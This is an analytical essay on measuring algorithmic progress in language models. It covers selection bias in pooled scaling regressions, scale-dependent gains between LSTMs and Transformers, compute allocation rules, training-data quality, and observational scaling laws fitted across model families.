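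A regression on log D and t leaves out u. As with any omitted variable, the error depends on how u changes with the variables that remain. By definition u has no time trend, so what matters is its relation to D. Let k be the average increase in u for each one-unit increase in log D among models of the same date, and let g be the yearly growth of log D. In a large sample, the note's results simplify to

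estimated exponent = β × (1 + k)

estimated rate = (r − kg) / (1 + k)

If the labs with the most data also have the best methods, k is positive, and the regression attributes part of the benefit of good methods to data. This makes the exponent too large and the estimated rate of progress too low. If the labs with the best methods use less data, k is negative and the estimated rate is too high. Both results hold as long as k is greater than −1, data has grown over time, and both data and better methods lower the loss.

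Better algorithms could go with either larger or smaller datasets. Large companies may have both the biggest datasets and the most skilled engineers. But a lab with better algorithms may be able to release the best model without much data, and if it only wants to lead, it has no reason to use more. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

The size of the bias depends on how closely data and time move together, because k is the covariance of u and log D divided by the part of the variance in log D that time does not explain. If the date explains 80% of the variance in log D, the same covariance gives a k five times as large as it would if data and date were unrelated. The parallel rise of scale and time that Ho and colleagues described therefore widens the confidence interval and also increases the bias from a given amount of selection.

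Whitfill tested the rule with a simulation that used the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. It set the true exponent to 0.37 and the true rate r to 0.45 a year, which compounds to a factor of 1.57 each year. It gave each model a random u and varied the correlation between u and log D from −1 to 1, with 1,000 runs for each value.

| Correlation between quality and data | Estimated yearly progress (true value 45%) |
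|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% |
| −0.5 | 93% |

The formulas give nearly the same numbers, 17% and 92%, if g is 0.95 and k is 0.25 or −0.25. The results are sensitive to the assumed spread of u, and Whitfill warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously. But even a moderate correlation can make progress look about a third or twice as fast as it is.

### The ninefold gap

To estimate the size of the bias, Whitfill compared Ho and colleagues' data exponent, 0.04, with the exponent of about 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues got by refitting the Chinchilla sweep. A sweep keeps the methods fixed, so differences between labs cannot bias its exponent. The rate of progress is the year coefficient divided by the exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument" because the two results could differ for many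 other reasons.

The note's own algebra suggests that selection cannot explain the whole gap. Selection distorts both the exponent and the year coefficient, but dividing by nine corrects only the exponent. For an exponent of 0.37 to appear as 0.04, k would have to be −0.89. With an estimated rate of 0.90 and data growth of 0.95, the true rate would then be −0.75, so the efficiency of methods would have halved every year. The implied rate is positive only if training data grew by less than about 12% a year.

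The pooled fit has no floor, which probably explains much of the rest. In the sweep formula, the exponent of 0.37 applies only to the part of the loss that comes from limited data, which is a small share of the total for large models. The pooled fit's exponent of 0.04 applies to a much larger share. A fairer comparison is the percentage fall in total loss when training data grows by 1%. The figures below come from Besiroglu and colleagues' formula.

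| Model | Loss | Fall in loss for 1% more data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 3.68 | 0.106% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 2.59 | 0.065% |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.97 | 0.014% |

The data term makes up a little under half of the loss at the pooled fit's reference point, so the corresponding figure is about 0.02%. The sweep's figure is five times as large for the smallest model in the table, three times as large for the middle one, and smaller for the largest.

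Ho and colleagues had noticed the discrepancy and attributed it mainly to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and over much of that range the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves have similar slopes. Their overall exponent for compute, about 0.05, also agrees with the 0.048 from Kaplan's sweep, which used no floor. They gave little weight to the missing floor because adding one to their formula left the exponents almost unchanged. But the fitted floor was about zero, so this check is little help in judging how a realistic floor would affect the exponents.

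The sweep exponent is uncertain too. Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported a data exponent of 0.285, which would make the gap sevenfold. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to an optimiser that stopped too early, and the original team confirmed this. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, refitted four published sweeps and found that curves matching the data equally well could diverge widely outside its range. Depending on the sweep, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

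The form of the equation also matters. *Skaling* (2026) reports that letting the parameter and data terms interact roughly halves the prediction error within the range of one large sweep. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling papers, finds that such choices can significantly change the conclusions.

### Ho's reply

In the 2026 essay, Ho conceded Whitfill's point, writing that the assumption of equal software quality across labs "is clearly false" and calling the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But Ho still thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, with a best guess of 10-fold and an 80% credible interval from 2 to 50. That figure covers all of training, including the stages after pre-training that the 2024 study left out, so it isn't a direct revision of the earlier threefold estimate.

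Ho mainly argues that different approaches all give fast rates, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates in the essay all come from observational data and, as Ho acknowledges, the approaches share similar weaknesses. If the labs with the best methods tend to use less compute, every one of these estimates could be too high even though they agree. Later estimates tend to be higher, such as the 6-fold annual rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), but they cover different models and partly include later stages of training.

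Ho's comparison of two individual models is more persuasive. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ho converted the difference into compute using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among earlier GPT models, and got a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The later of those models also had better methods, so the slope of that relationship is probably too steep. That would make Ho's estimate too low, because a steeper slope translates the same difference in scores into less compute.

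Other errors have the opposite effect and can overstate the gains from better methods. A small model can learn from text that a larger model generated, and the usual compute figures leave out the larger model's training. Developers may also have tuned newer models for a well-known test like MMLU.

Direct comparisons give the best reason to reject the ninefold correction. Dividing the logarithm of a threefold yearly gain by nine leaves a gain of about 1.13-fold a year, or threefold over nine years. Yet Ho and colleagues calculated that one change, from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data to Hoffmann's, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4, depending on the size of the model. That calculation uses the sweeps, so selection between labs does not affect it. In translation, Hernandez and Brown found that a Transformer matched a model from three years earlier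 with 61 times less compute, almost a fourfold gain each year. In image classification, they found a 44-fold gain, or 1.7-fold a year.

Progress by a factor of at least about 1.7 a year therefore seems well supported for the 2010s, and a factor of several is plausible for language. The evidence for a factor of 10 is much weaker. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old and new designs at several sizes and argue that many of the measured gains may come from using a few scale-dependent improvements at ever larger scale, so even the lower figures don't necessarily reflect a steady supply of new ideas.

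### Random budgets and instruments

Whitfill suggests two ways to remove the selection bias. One is to assign compute or algorithms at random. If a lottery decided how much data each lab used, labs with better methods would be no more likely than others to train large models. Then u and log D would be uncorrelated except by chance, and both formulas would give the true values.

In a joint essay, Ho and Whitfill propose a related experiment that would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much they improve their software. This would show how compute helps people find better methods, whereas a lottery that assigns compute to training runs would show how much compute helps when the methods stay the same. Ho and Whitfill also point out that testing improvements at the largest scales would take as much compute as a frontier training run.

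The other way is to find an instrument, something that changes how much compute a lab uses but is otherwise unrelated to the quality of its methods. Suppose that late chip deliveries, unrelated to the labs' skill, forced some labs to train on half as much data as planned, and that their losses averaged 3% higher than those of similar labs. In the simplified formula, the exponent is then log(1.03)/log(2), or 0.043. Better methods don't bias this estimate, because the delays didn't depend on them.

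A convincing instrument would be hard to find. A late chip delivery, for example, also leaves a lab with fewer chips for experiments, which could make its methods worse. If the affected labs used worse methods as well as less data, the estimated exponent would be too large and the estimated rate of progress too low. To avoid this, the delay would have to come after a lab had settled on its recipe but before it began the final training run.

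A single unbiased estimate of β would help considerably, because an analyst could then add β log D to the log loss of every model in the pool and regress the result on time alone. In Whitfill's formula, the unobserved quality u has no time trend, so it would add noise to this regression but no bias. The analyst would still need a reliable estimate of the floor. Without one, applying the sweep exponent of 0.37 to the pooled results would again imply that methods had become worse.

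## Retraining old and new architectures to check a pooled estimate

Researchers can also avoid the selection problem by training the old and new methods themselves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this with small language models to check Ho and colleagues' estimate, extrapolated from a pooled fit, that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient by 2023. They found only a small part of that gain in the small models, and attribute most of the rest to two changes of method that help more at larger scale. Their total depends on a long extrapolation and has changed since the paper's first version in November 2025. They accounted for a gain of 6,930 times in an abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, and 3,360 times in the latest revision.

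### One component at a time

The team began with ablations, swapping individual components of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer for older versions and checking the learning rate each time. They compared the compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
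| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Analysts often multiply the gains from individual components, but the product overstates the combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with the older normalisation, word-order encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern version is 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured 1.33. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer, whereas the product of the individual gains is 21.7. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in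 the Model T. Removing one part from a design built around it does extra damage, and ablation results include that damage in the component's measured value.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted to models of several sizes. Individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9 instead, and 2.7 is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

Even under generous assumptions, the total is far below 22,000. The team did not test three improvements, for which the literature gives estimated factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only some of their parameters), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying 7.9 by all three gives about 76.

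### Different exponents for LSTMs and Transformers

An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer compares each token directly with earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled sweeps of modern Transformers, retro Transformers and LSTMs on the same web text to see how the gap between the two architectures changes with scale.

| Model family | Exponent | Coefficient |
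|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The two Transformer lines are almost parallel, so the improvements since 2017 help about equally at every scale. The optimiser also made little difference to the exponent, which changed substantially only with the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

The exponents determine how the gain grows. Let C be the compute of an LSTM and T the compute of a modern Transformer that reaches the same loss. Once the floor is subtracted, the two losses are equal when

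86.2 × T^(−0.093) = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Solving for T shows that it grows as C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The compute-equivalent gain, C/T, therefore grows as C^(1 − 0.72), or C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9.

| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |
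| 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 94 |
| 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 340 |

If T is the Transformer's compute rather than the LSTM's, the gain grows as T^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or T^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 2.4. At 10^22 FLOP, the gain is about 340 if that is the LSTM's compute and about 3,250 if it is the Transformer's. The published totals appear to use the Transformer's compute, since the formula then gives about 1,400 for the retro Transformer at 2023 scale, close to the paper's 1,309.

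Ho and colleagues' formula has no term for a gain that grows with compute. When compute rises every year, such a gain can appear in the fit as a steady stream of new ideas.

The LSTM's exponent could be too low if Gundlach and colleagues tuned it less well at larger sizes, which would exaggerate the Transformer's advantage in the same way as the weak baselines in metric learning. They tuned the learning rate for each family and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer LSTM at every size. But they found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and acknowledge that a thorough search at all sizes might improve the result.

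The exponent also describes the LSTMs of the 2010s, not recurrent networks in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 380 training runs of a redesigned LSTM with 292 runs of a standard Transformer, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The redesigned network had a lower loss at every level of compute. Some of the team work at NXAI, the company behind the design, and the texts were long, which favours networks without the Transformer's compute-heavy comparisons. Gundlach and colleagues left this design out because they wanted a baseline from before the Transformer.

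### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's rule

Developers also changed how they divide compute between parameters and training data. Kaplan's 2020 sweep implied that the optimal parameter count grows as compute^0.73 and the optimal number of training tokens as compute^0.27. Hoffmann's 2022 sweep showed that the two should grow at about the same rate. At 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 41 billion parameters and 40 billion training tokens, while Hoffmann's formula gives 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens.

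To estimate the gain from switching, Gundlach and colleagues treated Hoffmann's formula as correct. They used it to calculate the loss of a model sized by Kaplan's rule, and then the compute that a model sized by Hoffmann's rule would need to match it. Their formula gives these gains:

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Hoffmann's rule |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
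| 10^24 | 18 |

The rules require about the same compute at small scale, so the mistake wasted a lot of compute only when developers trained much larger models. This improvement also depends on scale, although it does not follow a single power law.

The calculation has some weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues don't know which developers followed Kaplan's rule. They also used Hoffmann's original constants, which give a gain of 3.7 at 2023 scale, while Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants give about 2.4. *Skaling* tested the same type of formula on another large sweep, and the formula's prediction error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as within it.

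Both sweeps were controlled, so lab differences cannot explain why they disagreed. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point to the parameter count used by Kaplan's team, which left out the embedding table. This table stores a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word and makes up most of a very small model. Leaving it out made small models look smaller than they were, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models using Hoffmann's formula, counted their parameters as Kaplan's team had, and got an exponent close to 0.73.

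*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found two more causes. Kaplan's team left out the operations in the network's last layer, which understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3,000 steps of every run, a warmup so long that small models needed extra data to get past it. Because small runs used too much data, the best amount of data seemed to grow slowly with compute and the best model size quickly.

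All of these errors were largest for small models, so they changed the slope of the curve instead of just shifting it, even in a controlled sweep.

### Yearly progress of 63% or zero

When gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same method but more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% per year, but they are always twice as efficient as dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero.

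Most of the 63% follows from the growth of compute. With the retro Transformer's exponent, the gain over an LSTM grows as compute^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or compute^0.33. Notable models' compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or roughly 60%, a year. This growth requires no new discoveries, but it would fall to zero if compute stopped growing.

Steven Byrnes applied the point to Ho and colleagues' estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose Transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times at the scale of 2025. Someone who switched to Transformers in 2018 and changed nothing afterwards would seem to have improved their algorithms another tenfold by 2025. Byrnes calls the 8-month halving time "mostly a weird artifact". He estimates that better learning algorithms have contributed less than a factor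 of ten since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the correction of Kaplan's rule.

The estimated gain can be right for models at the frontier, since a large LSTM would have needed far more compute to match a modern Transformer, so "artifact" is too strong for some uses of the estimate. But the estimated rate is misleading when used to predict progress without compute growth. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which uses figures from an earlier version of the experiments, puts the total gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400 times with historical compute growth, but only 155 times with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. With compute fixed, the halving time rises from about 7 months to about 13, and almost all the remaining progress comes from the switch to Transformers.

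The estimate of zero yearly progress against dense Transformers is less certain, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and 20 times at 10^20, both growing with scale. If these studies are right, the same series of models would show some yearly progress against dense Transformers too, but the two estimates differ so much that the size of that progress is unclear.

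### Extrapolating to 2023

The largest Transformer and LSTM had 29 million and 20.5 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens, so these runs took about 2 × 10^17 and 10^17 FLOP. The fitted lines start at 10^16 FLOP, so the LSTM exponent was fitted over roughly one order of magnitude of compute. The total of 3,360 is for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's estimate of the frontier in 2023, which is about five orders of magnitude more compute than the largest runs used.

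The estimated total is the product of three gains: 352 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule, 3.7 for the switch to Hoffmann's rule, and about 2.6 for everything else. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The gain of 352 comes almost entirely from extending the fitted lines.

Gundlach and colleagues tested what would happen if the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents were 25% larger or smaller. The gap is 0.026, so a quarter of it is only 0.0065. They did this in two ways:

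| How the LSTM line changes | Lower total | Upper total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP and change the slope | 485 | 35,860 |
| Keep the coefficient and change the slope | 17 | 2.16 million |

The wider range is unrealistic. It comes from keeping the coefficient fixed, which pivots the line at 1 FLOP, 16 orders of magnitude below the data. Changing the exponent by 0.0065 then shifts the predicted loss above the floor by 27% at 10^16 FLOP, which the measurements rule out. The narrower range is consistent with the measurements but still spans a factor of 74.

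Errors as large as the 25% change are plausible, though that change is not a confidence interval. The statistical uncertainty in each exponent is at most 0.001, but this excludes tuning mistakes. Porian and colleagues found Transformer exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, depending on the setup, and Hoffmann's sweep gave 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer. An error of 0.0065 in the LSTM exponent would be smaller than the spread in Porian and colleagues' results for Transformers, which are far better studied.

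Anson Ho, who called the extrapolation "heroic" in an essay for Epoch AI, adds in the same essay that the importance of scale might depend on scale. Gains that grow steadily up to 10^17 FLOP could level off or speed up at 10^20. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods cannot easily explain.

### Better data

Ho thinks that much of what analysts call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Gundlach and colleagues could not test this with their method, because each dataset has a different minimum achievable loss, which makes losses on different datasets hard to compare. They cite a study that found most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

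In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han separated the effects of data and model design. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with every combination of recipe and dataset, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

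These gains also overlap. Multiplying them gives about 44, but the newest recipe with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest combination, a gain of 1.57 times per year. Ho and colleagues' threefold yearly rate would have produced a gain of more than 700 times over the same six years. Patel and Han attribute the difference mainly to the small scale of their experiments and their choice of benchmarks and of recipes for each year.

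Models score higher on the benchmarks when their training data resembles the tests. Those trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests use ordinary English. Careful filtering may also help small models more than large ones, which can learn from lower-quality text and need far more text overall. In that case, gains from data shrink with scale while gains from the Transformer grow.

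The twelvefold gain from better data could more than fill the remaining 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000. But Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of text, while Patel and Han measured correct answers to test questions. A dataset of educational web pages may greatly improve test scores without improving a model's predictions of the news articles in Penn Treebank as much. The gain from data therefore cannot simply be combined with the results of the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers.

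Byrnes offers a rough check on the whole account. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips. These factors multiply to 600, but the last three are guesses, and other combinations would fit as well.

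### Why researchers found methods that need scale

Researchers might have discovered scale-dependent methods because compute was growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they found methods suited to large runs because they expected to do large runs. With a fixed budget, they would have had less reason to look for such methods and no way to test them at scale. They might instead have found better methods for small runs, as academic labs already try to do.

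This matters for predictions about a world with limited compute. An extreme model in the same paper sets capability equal to min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. Progress might continue past that point if researchers can switch to different methods. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues compare methods that researchers found, so they cannot show what researchers would have found under a compute limit.

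### How far the experiments correct the pooled estimate

For a small model trained with around 10^16 FLOP, the tested methods and the literature estimates give a gain of at most about 76, so the pooled figure of 22,000 is too high by a factor of about 290. This correction does not depend on knowing which labs had better methods.

At the frontier, the experiments barely correct the estimate of 22,000, because their range of 485 to 35,860 includes it as well as values many times lower. Gundlach and colleagues also need a pooled trend, the growth of notable models' compute, to convert their gains at different scales into gains per year.

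Checking the total directly would mean training an LSTM with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which no one is likely to pay for. A smaller test would still narrow the range. If the team measured the LSTM's loss at 10^20 FLOP and kept the rest of the calculation, a 25% error in the exponent gap would give a range of about 1,100 to 14,000 instead of 485 to 35,860. One such run would cost about $1,000 at the price Thompson and colleagues assumed in 2022, though LSTMs use modern chips less efficiently and tuning would take many runs.

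## About a hundred public language models: slopes within and between families

Researchers who cannot afford large sweeps can use model families, which are sets of models that a developer has already trained at several sizes. Meta, for example, released Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each family amounts to a small controlled sweep. An analyst who pools many families but fits a separate line to each avoids the inflated slopes and Simpson reversals that come from fitting a single line to all of them.

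Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) made the best-developed attempt in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used about 100 public models and trained none of their own.

### From eight benchmarks to three capabilities

The main dataset has 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have been trained to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Each model has scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual skill. Ruan and colleagues took the scores from public leaderboards or ran the tests themselves with standard software, so the scores are more comparable than figures copied from many papers.

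They then used principal component analysis to reduce the eight scores to three numbers. The first is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, and each later one is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component, which they call general capability, weights all eight benchmarks positively and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The three together account for about 97%.

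Compute enters in the next step. For a model in family f with training compute C, they assume

capability = θ_f × log C + ν_f

where the slope θ_f and the intercept ν_f belong to the family. A last equation predicts the model's score on a new test:

log-odds of the score = β × capability + α

Each of the three capabilities has its own β, which is the same for every family, as is α. Families can differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but two models with the same capabilities should therefore get the same score, whoever trained them.

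Within families, a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component, but the slopes differed a great deal between families. The table gives five of the twelve published lines, with each line's height at 10^23 FLOP. Meta also developed OPT, Alibaba developed Qwen 1.5, a research institute in Abu Dhabi developed Falcon, and an international research project developed BLOOM.

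| Family | Slope per tenfold compute | First component at 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Falcon | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| OPT | 0.13 | −0.15 |

If all eight scores rise by 10 points, the first component rises by about 0.26, so Llama 2's slope corresponds to roughly 20 points per benchmark for each tenfold increase in compute, and OPT's to about 5.

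Different recipes explain only part of this fourfold difference. The first component is a sum of raw scores, so its slope also depends on where a family's models fall on the S-shaped curve. Many OPT and BLOOM models are small and score close to the guessing rate, while the Llama 2 models are on the steep part of the curve.

The lines can also be used to convert one family's compute into another's. At 10^23 FLOP, Qwen 1.5 reaches a level that Llama 2's line reaches at about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so its compute-equivalent gain over Llama 2 is a factor of 2.6. At 10^24 FLOP the gain falls to 1.8, because Llama 2's line is steeper. Ruan and colleagues do a similar conversion with all three components and use "Llama-2-equivalent" compute as the horizontal axis of their plots. They can therefore place GPT-4 on the axis from its scores alone, although OpenAI never published its compute.

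### What a separate slope costs

A family's intercept measures how well its models perform at a given level of compute, and its slope measures how much they improve with more compute. An analyst has to choose which of the two to let vary between families.

| Assumption | Numbers to estimate for 20 families | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all families | 2 | Better recipes in larger models bias the slope |
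| Separate intercepts, shared slope | 21 | Wrong for families that scale unusually well or badly |
| Separate intercepts and slopes | 40 | Each slope rests on a few models |

If the slope is known, one model is enough to estimate a family's intercept. Estimating the slope takes at least two models, and estimating its error takes at least three. Open families usually have only three to five sizes, so slopes fitted separately to each family are very uncertain.

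If scores scatter around a family's true line with a standard deviation of 2 points, three models spaced like Llama 2's give a slope with a standard error of 2.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the analyst estimates the scatter from those three models, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is about ±35 points, which is too wide to be useful. A fourth model in the same range narrows it to about ±12 points. If 20 families of three models share one slope, the interval is ±1.2 points.

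A good fit within a small family also proves little. A line fitted to three points of pure noise explains more than 90% of the variation about one time in five. The evidence for straight lines in Ruan and colleagues' data is that all twelve published families slope upwards and fit closely.

Statisticians often compromise with a mixed-effects model, which treats each family's slope as a draw from a common distribution. The estimate for a family is then a weighted average of its own slope and the average slope, and the weight on its own slope is

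V / (V + SE²)

where V is the variance of the true slopes across families and SE is the standard error of this family's slope. The twelve published slopes average 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If Llama 2's own slope of 0.52 had a standard error of 0.15, the two would get equal weight and the estimate would be 0.41. A family with more models keeps more of its own slope.

This partial pooling reduces noise but, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes, it does not remove confounding. When the intercepts are also drawn from a common distribution, the fit uses part of the variation between families to estimate the slope, so differences in recipes can bias the estimate again. Estimating every intercept freely avoids this but adds one parameter per family.

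Groups other than families also need their own levels. *AI Cartography* (2026) fitted a mixed-effects model to scores from many benchmarks and attributed 43% of the variance to differences between benchmarks, 8.6% to the models' contributors and 4.2% to architecture.

### Predicting held-out models

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and predicted the other 30. They chose four tasks that earlier work had called emergent, meaning that small models fail and larger ones suddenly succeed. For comparison, they fitted one S-shaped curve for all families, using compute alone. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

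| Task | Compute alone | Three capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value, because otherwise the fit would have included too many models with nearly perfect scores. They also removed GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, from the inputs.

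Ruan and colleagues guarded against overfitting by publishing their fitted curves in May 2024 and checking them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves extrapolated well to the new models.

The comparison favours the capability method, however, because that method uses the target model's scores on the other benchmarks, while the compute curve uses only the size of the training run. The smaller errors therefore show mainly that benchmark scores are correlated, so a model that does well on general knowledge and programming also tends to do well on arithmetic. They don't show how well anyone could predict the score of an untrained model, which would also require the family's line from compute to capability.

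The tests on AI agents are smaller. Predictions for the strongest models had a typical error of 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard, two benchmarks of multi-step tasks. But the held-out group included only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for AgentBench, and only GPT-4 for AgentBoard.

The method is more useful for judging techniques applied after training. On GSM8K, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.09 for each tenfold increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute, and by 2.04 when the prompt included worked reasoning steps for the model to imitate. The benefit of this prompting therefore grows with capability. Sampling five answers and combining them raised the slope much less, from 1.97 to 2.19. A developer could learn this from public models without training any.

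### Why the family slopes are not causal effects

Ruan and colleagues say that their laws apply mainly to techniques used after training and do not guide training decisions the way a sweep does. One reason is that compute can grow through more parameters or more data. All three Llama 2 models trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the family's slope measures the gain from more parameters with data fixed. A developer who increased both might get a different gain. Ruan and colleagues also assume that every model in a family has the same efficiency and that no test questions leaked into the training data.

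The capabilities may be less distinct than their names suggest. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that scale predicts scores so strongly that the first component mostly stands in for the number of parameters. Kearns fitted an alternative model in which size influences several capabilities, and each capability influences scores with some measurement error. It predicted held-out tasks more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method. If the first component mostly reflects size, its straight-line relation to compute within a family is less surprising.

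### Sharing slopes and borrowing constants

Forecasting a model that nobody has trained requires some assumption about its family's slope. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, let each family have its own intercepts but use the same slopes for all. They assume that a few skills produce the scores on all benchmarks. For family i and skill k,

skill = α_ik + b_k × log(parameters) + c_k × log(tokens) + d_k × log(parameters) × log(tokens)

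Only α depends on the family. Parameters and tokens enter separately, so two models with the same compute can have different skills.

Maia Polo and colleagues used 30 families and 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each family they tested, they kept only the smallest model in the data and predicted the larger ones. A separate slope can't be fitted to a single model. Their prediction errors were often lower than those of a shared compute curve and of an adaptation of Ruan and colleagues' components. The results were similar when they kept the two smallest models, which let the alternatives use family-specific slopes.

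The method is less convincing as a guide to training. For the skill they label instruction following, the best use of 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP under the fitted equation is to train a model with 300 million parameters on 3.24 trillion tokens. That is about 10,800 tokens per parameter, compared with about 64 at 10^22 FLOP under Hoffmann's formula. Some of the gap may be real, since Hoffmann's team minimised loss instead of maximising a skill. But developers often train every size in a family on the same text, as Meta did with Llama 2. The family intercepts then absorb the effect of the token count, and the token slope is estimated from the minority of families in which the count varies.

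Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, examined how far one family's scaling fit can help predict another's loss. They collected 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 curves of Hoffmann's form. All five constants differed between families, often dramatically. But when they took the two constants in the parameter-count term from earlier work, a single run from the new family was sometimes enough to fit the rest.

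Prediction error varied widely between families. For OLMo, predictions from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model were within 1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's loss. For OPT, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when made from the 8.7-billion-parameter model, 25% from the 13-billion-parameter model and 15% from the 30-billion-parameter model.

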